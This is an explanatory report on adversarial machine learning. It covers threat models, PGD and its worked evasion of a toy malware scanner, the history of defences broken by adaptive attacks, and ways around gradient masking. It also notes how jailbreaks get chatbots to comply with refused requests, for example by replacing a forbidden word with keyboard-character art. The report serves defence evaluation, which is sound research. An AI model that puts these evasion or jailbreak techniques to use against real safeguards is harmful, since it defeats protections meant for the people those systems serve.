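# White-box attacks as the benchmark for defences, and what their results say about realistic attackers

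## Attacks, defences and what the attacker is assumed to know

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. The field centres on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model give a wrong output. An adversarial example may be a photograph with faint noise added, a malicious file padded with harmless content, a road sign with stickers on it, or a prompt that gets a chatbot to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The attacker uses these inputs on a model that has already been trained. Tampering with the training data is a different kind of attack, called poisoning, which has its own literature.

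By 2004 researchers had shown that spammers could beat simple spam filters in this way. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective method for computing such inputs against neural networks, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, recounts in its taxonomy of attacks. Researchers then developed defences, which are changes to a model, its training or the software around it that are meant to stop the attacks. But a claim that a defence works means little unless we know what kind of attacker it works against.

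### The threat model

That statement is the threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources they have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use a coarser list of goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without a threat model, a defence's claims are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

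An attacker may want any error at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the attacker usually wants a malicious file to pass as harmless and has little use for the reverse. An attacker may also want a confident error. Biggio, Corona and colleagues point out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013) that a defender can shift the threshold slightly to catch a file that only just crosses the decision boundary, so a sensible attacker pushes the file well past the boundary.

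For images, the allowed changes are usually small. The researcher picks a measure of distance and a limit, ε, and counts only altered images within ε of the original. Under the most common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) follows the RobustBench leaderboard in setting ε to 8/255 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger ones in ImageNet. These limits are eight and four steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors concede that limits of this kind match real threats poorly, but keep them because they are exact. Other domains need other rules. Altered malware must still do its damage, and an attacker who edits a malicious PDF can add content but cannot safely remove it.

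The attacker's budget covers computing time, queries to the target and the number of attempts. It is separate from the "perturbation budget", many papers' term for ε, which limits changes to the input. Computing time is rarely a meaningful limit. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, observes that no reasonable threat model allows an attacker 10 or 100 optimisation steps but forbids 1,000. Queries to someone else's server are more limited, because the owner can count and cap them.

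### Levels of access

Knowledge comes in degrees, and the useful way to sort them is by what each lets the attacker compute.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, so they can run the model privately as often as they like and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is, and its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input feature, such as a pixel. One backward pass through the network computes this rate for every feature, which tells the attacker which way to change each one to increase the loss.

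An attacker who can't see the model's weights but can see its output scores, such as the probability it assigns to each class, has to estimate the gradient by trial. The crudest method nudges one feature up, then down, and compares the two scores. This takes two queries per feature. An ImageNet picture at the usual 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so a full estimate would take 301,056 queries. Practical attacks sample directions more cleverly and need far fewer.

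If the target returns only a label, the attacker learns nothing from most small changes to the input, because the label stays the same. The attacker can still tell which side of the decision boundary a point lies on, and can use this to find the boundary between a correctly classified image and a misclassified one, then move along it towards the original. An attacker faces a similar problem with a chatbot that returns only text, though a paragraph carries more information than a label.

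The attacker with the least access has no contact with the target before the attack. They can compute exact gradients only for a surrogate, a model of their own that they hope makes the same mistakes as the target. They build the attack on the surrogate and deliver it to the target once. Fenaux et al. reserve the term "black-box" for attackers who query the target, and put these transfer attacks in a separate class. This report follows the more common usage, as does *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), and counts both as black-box.

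Each level of access includes the ones below it, since an attacker with the weights can compute the scores, and the scores reveal the answer. Grey-box access does not fit neatly on this scale, because it concerns what the attacker knows besides the model's outputs. They may know the architecture, the features or the training data but not the weights, and may or may not be able to send queries. For example, the "limited knowledge" attacker of Biggio and colleagues knows the type of classifier and how it represents a file, gathers similar files from another source, and trains a surrogate on them. If the attacker can query the target, they label those files with its verdicts, so the surrogate also copies the target's mistakes. Grey-box knowledge therefore mostly helps the attacker build a better surrogate. NIST also classifies an attacker who has the parameters and lacks only the training data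 as grey-box. For evasion attacks, "white-box" describes this attacker better, because they can compute every gradient of the deployed model.

### White-box, adaptive and worst-case

"White-box" describes what the attacker knows, "adaptive" describes whether someone designed the attack for the specific defence being tested, and "worst-case" concerns whether a harmful input exists at all. People often use these terms interchangeably. For example, NIST's definition of a white-box attack includes adaptive attacks, and NIST gives testing against "worst-case adversaries" as the main reason for studying white-box attacks.

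Suppose a researcher adds a defence to an image classifier, downloads a standard gradient attack and runs it with default settings on the defended model. The attack is white-box because it uses the model's real weights and gradients, but it is not adaptive because it hasn't been changed to suit the new defence. Carlini and colleagues hold that such a test is of very limited use, because researchers tuned the existing attacks against existing defences and the attacks may fail on a new one. Carlini illustrates this with a toy cipher that shifts every letter 13 places, which an attacker can break by shifting the letters back by 13. If the defender changes the shift to 14, the old attack fails, but the cipher is as weak as before.

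An attack can also be black-box and adaptive. Some defences make a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the harmful inputs (gradient masking). An attacker who knows of such a defence can recover usable gradients without seeing the weights, by sending the model inputs and recording the labels it returns. Black-box attackers can also adapt to preprocessing, which is any step that alters an image before the model receives it. Djilani et al. cite an experiment in which preprocessing cut the effectiveness of black-box attacks sevenfold when the attacker ignored it, but gave little protection once the attacker designed the attack around it.

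Worst-case robustness is a property of the model and the set of allowed changes, with no attacker in it. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, it depends on

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y),$$

the highest loss $L$ that the model $f$ incurs on any input in the allowed set $S(x)$. Computing this exactly is usually intractable. For the common distance limits, Djilani and colleagues note, the problem of computing exact robustness is NP-hard even with a single-layer network, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Random testing is a poor substitute. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attack searches far better than chance does, yet the logic stays lopsided: one success proves that a harmful input exists, while any number of failures leaves the question open. Closing it takes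 a certificate, a proof that no allowed change alters the model's decision.

### Projected gradient descent, with numbers

The standard white-box attack on images is projected gradient descent, PGD for short. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as a direct attempt at the maximisation above. Its update rule is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big).$$

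Each iteration computes the gradient of the loss at the current point and moves every feature by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the allowed set, the projection Π moves it to the nearest allowed point.

A classifier with two features is small enough to follow by hand. Take an imaginary PDF scanner in which $x_1$ measures how much script a file contains and $x_2$ how much ordinary text, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The scanner computes

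$$g(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$$

and flags the file as malicious when $g$ is positive. The attacker's file sits at (0.60, 0.30), where $g$ = 0.40. They may move each feature by at most ε = 0.20 and take steps of α = 0.08.

The gradient of a linear score is its weights, here (2, −1), at every point. For a malicious file, the loss rises as $g$ falls, so each step lowers $x_1$ by 0.08 and raises $x_2$ by 0.08. This lowers the score by 0.08 × (2 + 1) = 0.24.

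| Step | After the move | After projection | Score g | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.60, 0.30) | 0.40 | malicious |
| 1 | (0.52, 0.38) | (0.52, 0.38) | 0.16 | malicious |
| 2 | (0.44, 0.46) | (0.44, 0.46) | −0.08 | harmless |
| 3 | (0.36, 0.54) | (0.40, 0.50) | −0.20 | harmless |

The attack has succeeded by step 2, and the third step increases the model's confidence in the wrong class. The third step also goes outside the allowed square, where $x_1$ must be at least 0.40 and $x_2$ at most 0.50, so the projection moves the point back to the corner at (0.40, 0.50). A fourth step would end at the same corner.

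With a linear classifier this corner is the true worst case, because no allowed point can lower the score by more than ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, 0.20 × 3 = 0.60. If ε is cut to 0.10, the largest possible drop is 0.30, which leaves the score at 0.10 or above. This calculation is a small certificate that no allowed change fools the scanner. The rules on changes matter as much as their size. Suppose ε is 0.20 again, and the weights and the attacker's knowledge are the same, but the attacker can only add content, so neither feature may fall. The best they can reach is (0.60, 0.50), where the score is 0.20 and the scanner still flags the file.

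In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, so the attack has to recompute it at every step and can get stuck at a local peak of the loss when there are higher ones elsewhere. The usual remedy is to restart from many random points in the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but allowed that their search might have missed isolated higher peaks.

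### Why text is different

Gradient attacks are harder to apply to text than to images because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot change by a small amount. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The attacker can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers, but a small step along it produces a list that matches no token. Biggio and his co-authors had met the same difficulty with discrete features, where gradient descent passes through points that no real file could occupy and the attacker has to look for a feasible neighbour that lowers the score. Gradient attacks on text therefore use the gradient to suggest substitutions, then run the model on the candidates to see which ones help. The gradient describes the loss only close to the current point, so it can predict the effect of swapping a whole word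 badly.

Text also lacks a natural ε, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while rewriting every word can preserve it. NIST gives the example of a chatbot that refused a plainly worded request but complied when a drawing made of keyboard characters replaced the forbidden term, although the two prompts meant the same thing. In a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, the attacker often doesn't need to stay close to any original text. Success depends on the model's answer, which a person or program has to judge.

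### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Two figures carry most of the results in this field. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For $n$ inputs and a set Δ of allowed changes,

$$\mathrm{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum over all of Δ is the worst case again, so in practice researchers replace it with whatever their attack finds. The result can only err upwards: true robust accuracy is at most the accuracy that survives the attack, and a feeble attack produces a flattering number. When there are several attacks, an input should count as robust only if it survives all of them. If one attack fools the model on half the images and another on the other half, each alone suggests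 50%, and the right estimate is zero.

Attack success rate looks at the same events from the attacker's side. Djilani and his co-authors define it, for an attack $A$, as the share of inputs on which the attack changes the model's answer:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(f, A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)\big].$$

For a model that makes no mistakes on clean inputs, the attack's success rate equals one minus the accuracy under attack. Otherwise the two can differ. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly. An attack makes it misclassify 30 of those and changes 5 of its wrong answers to different wrong answers. Accuracy under attack is then 50%. The success rate is 35% by the formula above, or 37.5% (30 of 80) for those who count only the images the model originally got right.

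With language models, the attack success rate depends on further choices. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is meaningful only once the researcher has specified what counts as success, which harmful requests are in scope and under what conditions the attacker works. The program or person judging the answers applies the definition of success imperfectly, and their mistakes affect the measured rate.

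The number of tries can matter even more. Suppose that single attempts succeed 10% of the time against each of two models. With the first model, every attempt succeeds on a tenth of the requests and none succeed on the rest, while with the second, each attempt has a 10% chance of success on any request. After 50 independent tries per request, the attacker has succeeded on 10% of requests with the first model and on more than 99% with the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect on 100 harmful prompts. As they raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, the average single-try success rate stayed mostly flat until the highest values, but the spread of success probabilities across prompts changed greatly. They liken comparing one attack's best-of-many rate with another's single-try rate to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old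 one by three-year survival.

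## The argument for testing defences under full access

Reviewers expect a new defence to survive an attacker who has the model's weights, even when the defender plans to keep those weights on a private server. The case for this practice has four premises. An attacker with the weights can do anything an attacker without them can. Defenders can't rely on keeping a design secret. Gradients speed up the search for harmful inputs so much that a short test can stand in for an attacker who spends much longer. And defences that passed weaker tests have usually failed when tested properly. All four premises are largely right, but each supports a narrower conclusion than people tend to draw.

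### A stronger attacker can imitate a weaker one

An attacker who steals a company's image classifier can attack it with gradients, but can also use every method open to an outsider. They can feed inputs to the stolen copy and read its answers, as an outsider would with the company's server, or train a surrogate and build a transfer attack on it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) states the general rule that a more powerful adversary "can always mimic a weaker one".

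To write this down, fix the attacker's goal, the allowed changes and the budget. Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{black}}$ be the set of attacks available without the weights and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{white}}$ the set available with them. Let $W(f)$ be the share of inputs for which some allowed change alters the model's answer, whether or not anyone can find it. Since $\mathcal{A}_{\text{black}} \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{white}}$,

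$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{black}}} \mathrm{ASR}(f,A) \;\le\; \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{white}}} \mathrm{ASR}(f,A) \;\le\; W(f).$$

Adding attacks to a set can't lower the success rate of the best one. Carlini and colleagues rely on this when they write that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, and that the reverse does not hold.

The inequality compares the best white-box attack with the best black-box attack. A researcher only has results for the white-box attack they ran, which may do worse than a good black-box one. Suppose a gradient attack fools a model on 40 of 100 images and a black-box query attack fools it on 55, with 25 images in common. The gradient attack's 40% is then not an upper bound on the success rate of attackers without the weights. But an attacker with the weights could run both attacks and fool the model on 70 images,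 so the best white-box success rate is at least 70%.

Gilmer and his co-authors call results like this "hardness inversion", where a defence appears more robust against the more powerful attacker. They treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation, for example because the white-box attack got stuck at a local peak. Carlini recommends looking at the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded, working out why the white-box attack missed them, and improving that attack.

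The weights must also belong to the model under attack. If the defender retrains every week, an attacker with last month's copy may know less about the current model than someone who can query it.

### What the attacker may change

A more serious limit is that the inequality holds only under the conditions we fixed at the start. It does not apply to an attacker who lacks the weights but may change more of the input. If a white-box test covers a set of changes $S$ and the real attacker can use a larger set $S'$, then some of the attacker's inputs lie outside the test, even though the test allows full knowledge of the weights.

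Gilmer and colleagues argue that this is the usual situation. They sort attackers by what they are allowed to submit and look for a real system that matches each case.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes no person could notice | No convincing case found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
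| Anything that looks like a genuine input | A disguise that must get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The small distance limits common in image research come closest to the top row, which has no convincing case. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing anything about machine learning.

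Gilmer and his co-authors also tested the point on Mądry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits. Many researchers had tried to break that defence, but in 2018 it was still unbroken under its own rules, which let each pixel change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and his co-authors dropped the limit and required only that the digit stay recognisable. When they altered background pixels and left the digit alone, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. They then tried drawing a line at a random angle across the image. This required no access to the model's weights, architecture or training data, and it took a median of six queries to cause a mistake.

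Carlini and colleagues argue that small changes are still worth testing, because a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. The argument is sound, since an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones. But the test is informative mainly when the defence fails, because passing it gives little reassurance about an attacker who can make larger changes.

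A defence can even make matters worse for that attacker's victims. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Any defence that lowers accuracy on such inputs makes this easier. They reproduce one comparison in which a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of the tested kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagrees, arguing that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models.

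### Kerckhoffs's principle and what may stay secret

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Armies were then adopting the telegraph, and they regularly lost equipment, codebooks and soldiers to the other side. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system".

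Kerckhoffs still allowed armies to keep the key secret. The key is the short piece of information that sets up the cipher for a particular message or day, and the army can pick another one if the enemy captures it. But if the cipher's security depends on a hidden design and the enemy works it out, the army has to invent a new cipher, distribute it and retrain everyone who uses it.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They argue that a defender can't reasonably expect to hide the defence's algorithm, even from a black-box attacker. They allow small secrets if the defender can replace them efficiently after a leak and an attacker can't extract any information about them by querying the system. Random numbers that the model draws afresh for each input qualify, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector that the model adds to every output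 doesn't qualify, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

Weights could be compared to a key or to a design, but by the two conditions they make a poor key. Replacing them requires retraining the model, which can be slow and expensive. Every answer the model gives also reveals something about them, which helps an attacker train a surrogate.

If a company's weights leak, training a new model in the same way may not stop attackers, because many attacks built on the old model could still work on the new one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) split the MNIST training set in half, trained one network on each half and built attacks on the first network. The attacks fooled the second network 98% of the time.

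But hiding the weights did make the attack harder. The attacks that carried over to the second network changed each image by 5.1 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (the ℓ2 norm). An attacker with the target's own weights needed a change of only 2.05. Carlini and Wagner repeated both tests on a network with a detector trained into it, and the figures rose to 5.3 and 2.26. In this experiment, withholding the weights increased the change far more than the detector did.

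Kerckhoffs's principle alone doesn't justify white-box testing. Under the principle, the defender assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, the training method and the defence, which describes a grey-box attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an influential 2018 study of broken defences, sets its minimum at the same level, where every threat model should grant query access and knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, but need not grant the weights.

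Gilmer and colleagues quote an older warning that a threat model can be too pessimistic if it gives the attacker unrealistic knowledge. Their example is a social media site that might ban users the first time they upload a forbidden image. An attacker there may get very few queries and is even less likely to have the weights.

Overestimating what an attacker knows matters only if the defence fails. A defence that really does resist the best white-box attack also resists attackers who know less but have the same goal, allowed changes and budget. If it fails, the failure may have depended on knowledge that no real attacker will have, and the defender may discard a defence that would have worked. Defences that depend on a secret key are the clearest case.

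### Gradients make the search cheap

White-box access also makes testing easier. With the crude up-and-down method described earlier, an outsider would need about 301 million queries for a 1,000-step attack on an ImageNet picture. Better methods need far fewer, but the outsider still has to use queries to get information that the white-box tester gets with almost no effort.

Full access lets the tester run an attack until it stops improving, which few outsiders can do. Carlini recommends plotting the success rate against the number of steps to check that it levels off. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, he had always seen the curve level off within 1,000 steps. After that, an attacker gains little by running the same method for longer.

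There is some direct evidence that attacks without gradients find fewer adversarial examples. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a public ranking of image defences, reviews earlier leaderboards, including one that ranked models by their resistance to RayS. RayS was then among the best attacks that use only a model's predicted labels, but the leaderboard's robust accuracies still tended to be too high, even compared with those the defences' designers had reported.

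The advantage disappears under gradient masking. For example, one design keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image cause large jumps in the output. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that black-box attacks sometimes did better than gradient attacks on functions that are hard to differentiate. An attacker with the weights can run black-box attacks too, so this doesn't contradict the inclusion argument, but a tester who runs only gradient attacks may stop too early. Carlini therefore advises also running several gradient-free attacks, and trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images to check that nothing obvious was missed.

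Gradients also don't shorten the time a person needs to work out how to attack a new defence. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, studied networks that classify items using the links between them, such as citations between scientific papers. They needed about half an hour for a first working attack on one defence and three days for another, and they developed the adjustments for some other defences over a longer period. Tramèr and his co-authors conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. A short test can therefore stand in for an attacker who has more computing time, but less well for one who has more ideas.

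### The record of weak tests

The historical argument begins with detectors, which are designed to spot and reject adversarial images rather than classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers. They attacked each one first as someone unaware of the detector, then as someone with full access. When a detector stopped only the unaware attacker, they also tried an attacker who knew the detector's training method but not its parameters.

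A standard attack looks for a small change to the input that produces the wrong label. In the full-access tests, the change also had to avoid triggering the detector. The table gives five of the results, with the size of the changes again measured in ℓ2 distance.

| Detection method | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full access |
|---|---|---|
| An extra output class for adversarial images (MNIST) | Catches 98.5% | Attack always succeeds; average change rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
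| A second network that reads the first one's inner layers (CIFAR-10) | Catches 81%, with 28% false alarms | Attack succeeds; average change rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| A check on how typical the last hidden layer's values are (MNIST) | Catches the attacks | Attack succeeds; average change rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| A check on whether randomised versions of the network agree (MNIST) | Catches 75% | Attack succeeds 98% of the time; average change rises from 2.05 to 3.68 |
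| Blurring the image first (MNIST) | Undoes 80% of attacks | Attack succeeds; no larger change needed |

Blurring failed because it is a fixed calculation on neighbouring pixels, so the attacker can treat it as one more layer of the network and compute gradients through it. Of the ten methods, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One detector worked on MNIST because pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always exactly zero, and standard attacks change them. CIFAR-10 images have no such blank border, and on them the method showed no difference between clean and adversarial images.

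The randomised detector is the most instructive of the ten. Carlini and Wagner's first full-access attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They found that their search was following a badly scaled function, replaced it with an average over several fixed versions of the network, and reached a 98% success rate. If they had stopped after the first attempt, their white-box test would have greatly overstated the detector's strength, even though they had run it honestly.

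Researchers changed how they tested defences fairly quickly. In 2018 Carlini argued that stopping existing attacks was no longer an achievement, because well over half of more than 200 defence papers had already done it. Tramèr and colleagues report that designers used adaptive attacks to test almost none of their defences in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" examines whether better tests had produced better defences. It covers thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, chosen to represent a range of strategies, and reports attacks that circumvented all of them. In most cases, the attack reduced the defended model's accuracy to that of a baseline model. When sent the results, the designers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

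The earlier tests were often called adaptive but weren't adapted to the defence being tested. Some designers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without asking what needed to change. Others made the attack maximise a quantity that didn't track success, so even a perfect search could have ended on an image that didn't fool the defence. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and his co-authors don't say that the ideas behind the defences are worthless, since better versions of some might still help.

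The same thing happened a few years later in research on graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none of their designers had tried adaptive attacks. The team chose seven defences before running any experiments, usually the most cited of each type. All seven were less robust than claimed, and some did worse than a network with no defence. One defence's accuracy fell to 9% when the attacker could alter 5% of the links in the graph.

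This record is strong evidence for adaptive testing, but weaker evidence that the tester needs the target's weights, because in several of Carlini and Wagner's experiments the attacker succeeded without them. Against the extra-class detector, an attacker who trained their own copy on different data succeeded 98% of the time. Against the randomised detector, the attacker succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% with changes about 15% larger. Full access to a model still mattered, because the researchers designed each attack on a model they could inspect and then transferred it to one they couldn't.

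Gilmer and colleagues also object that some detector papers never said whether the defender had to anticipate every attack or could respond to attacks already in use, as spam filter operators do all the time. An attack method that ignores the defender's model always produces the same kind of input, so the defender can collect samples and learn to recognise them. A detector that Carlini and Wagner broke might still be useful to a defender who can respond in this way, at least until the attackers adapt. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have spared the field some of its cycle of defences and refutations.

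### How the rule reads today

RobustBench probably states the norm most clearly for image classifiers. Croce and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model fully, and they score models with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, and the fourth is a black-box query attack. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed on, so an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Including a black-box attack guards against the inversion that Gilmer and colleagues describe.

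The project's online description gives a small example of why the choice of attack matters. On 50 CIFAR-10 images, a standard PGD attack left one defended model with 58% accuracy. The first part of AutoAttack brought this down to 54% and the second to 52%.

Croce and his co-authors accept only models that meet three conditions:

- The model's gradients with respect to the input must not be zero in general. This excludes models that round their inputs so coarsely that small changes have no effect on the output.
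- The model must not use randomness when it classifies an image. If the same image can get different labels on different runs, robust accuracy needs a different definition.
- The model must not solve an optimisation problem while it classifies an image, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break the leaderboard's rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, though their project description makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees. They concede in the paper that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models. When AutoAttack's own checks suggest a score is unreliable, they run adaptive attacks themselves, and they publish any lower score that outsiders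 find.

The strongest CIFAR-10 model in the project's collection, from 2024, classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The undefended model listed for comparison classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero. The ranking can reverse for other kinds of image changes. On 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, an undefended model scored 74.4%, while three models from the leaderboard scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. But fog was an unfavourable example for the defended models, whose training does help on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over many kinds of image damage.

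*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that the test is too harsh. It argues that AutoAttack's changes at the standard limit of 8/255 are so easy to detect that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that such attacks would almost never succeed in practice. That is a fair point about an attacker who uses AutoAttack unmodified. But none of its four attacks is designed to avoid a detector, and Carlini and Wagner saw a 98.5% detection rate collapse once the attack was designed to do so. The paper's finding is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who knows that the detector is there.

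NIST's definition of a white-box attack includes adaptive attacks, which is consistent with the leaderboard. Carlini and colleagues, whose advice shaped much of current practice, are more flexible about access than their reputation suggests. They write that protecting a particular spam detector from people who can't access the model requires a very different evaluation from studying the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision system. In both cases, though, they expect the tester to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

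## Why surviving a white-box test can mislead

When a defence survives a white-box test, the result shows only that one attack failed. The inclusion argument concerns the best attack that anyone with the weights could run, and the tester doesn't know how far their own attack falls short of it. If it falls far short, the defence can appear more robust to a stronger attacker than to a weaker one, which Gilmer and colleagues call a hardness inversion.

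### What each kind of result can prove

Fix a set of test inputs and a set of allowed changes. Let $C$ be the share of inputs for which a certificate proves the model's answer safe, $R$ the share that withstand every allowed change, and $R_A$ the share that withstand one particular attack $A$. For every attack,

$$C \le R \le R_A.$$

The middle term, $R$, is worst-case robustness, which is what a defender wants to know. As we have seen, an attack never underestimates it, so $R_A$ is never below $R$. A certificate covers only safe inputs, but the proof method may fail on some of them, so $C$ never exceeds $R$.

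The right-hand inequality holds for both white-box and black-box attacks, and we can't use it to predict which of two attacks will give the lower figure. We can be sure the white-box figure will be lower only if the white-box attack searches at least as well as the black-box one.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack achieves. Nobody can compute obscurity exactly, since that would require knowing the true worst case. Uesato and colleagues argue that it is still easier to reason about than robustness, because a designer can ask whether the planned test would find harmful inputs if there were any.

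Suppose two defended classifiers each label 100 test images correctly. For each classifier, 70 of the images have an allowed change that would fool it, so both have 30% worst-case robustness. One has ordinary gradients and the other has masked gradients. A researcher who doesn't know any of this runs a white-box attack and a transfer attack on both.

| | Ordinary gradients | Masked gradients |
|---|---|---|
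| Breakable images | 70 | 70 |
| Images the white-box attack breaks | 60 | 10 |
| Images the transfer attack breaks | 20 | 55 |
| Robustness measured by the white-box attack | 40% | 90% |
| Robustness measured by the transfer attack | 80% | 45% |

For the classifier with ordinary gradients, the white-box result proves that worst-case robustness is at most 40%, which is close to the truth. The transfer result proves only that it is at most 80%. Outsiders may be able to break more than the 20 images broken by transfer, because another attacker may have a better surrogate. The white-box result is a better guide to what outsiders could achieve, but it isn't a strict limit, because the attack missed ten breakable images and an outsider might find a way to break some of them.

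For the classifier with masked gradients, the white-box result of 90% is a valid upper bound on robustness, but it is too far above the true figure to be useful. An owner who assumes that attackers without the weights must do worse will expect at most 10 successes, but a transfer attack achieves 55. The transfer attack therefore gives a tighter bound of 45%. Counting an image as robust only if it survives both attacks gives a figure between 35% and 45%, depending on how many images both attacks break. A leaderboard that used only the white-box attack would rank this classifier far above the other one, though the two are equally robust.

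### How gradients become useless

We can produce the masked case with the PDF scanner from the first section. It computed $g(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$, and PGD moved a malicious file from (0.60, 0.30) to (0.40, 0.50), where it scored −0.20 and passed as harmless. Suppose the owner now rounds both features to the nearest tenth before computing the score. The score is then flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. The gradient at the attacker's file is zero, so PGD doesn't move it. The tester records the file as robust, even though the attacker can still move it to (0.40, 0.50), where it still scores −0.20.

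In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design, as it does here. They identify three causes and give a way around each. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still uses the same three categories.

**Non-differentiable steps.** Rounding and JPEG compression leave the attacker with a gradient that is zero, undefined or wrong. The attacker can get around this by running the real defence to compute the output, then using a smooth approximation of the non-differentiable step to compute the gradient. Athalye and his co-authors call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. With the scanner, the attacker can treat rounding as if it did nothing, which restores the gradient (2, −1), and the attack succeeds on its second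 step, as it did before.

Some defences add randomness by resizing the image by a random amount or switching off random parts of the network. A gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws to look for a change that works on most of them, a technique called Expectation over Transformation.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients.** Some defences clean up the image by running an optimisation loop before they classify it. To compute a gradient through the loop, the attacker has to treat it as a very deep network and multiply the effects of all its steps. If each of 200 steps halves the gradient, the result is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic and is stored as zero. The attacker can approximate the loop with something simpler, or rewrite the problem so that the search doesn't pass through the loop.

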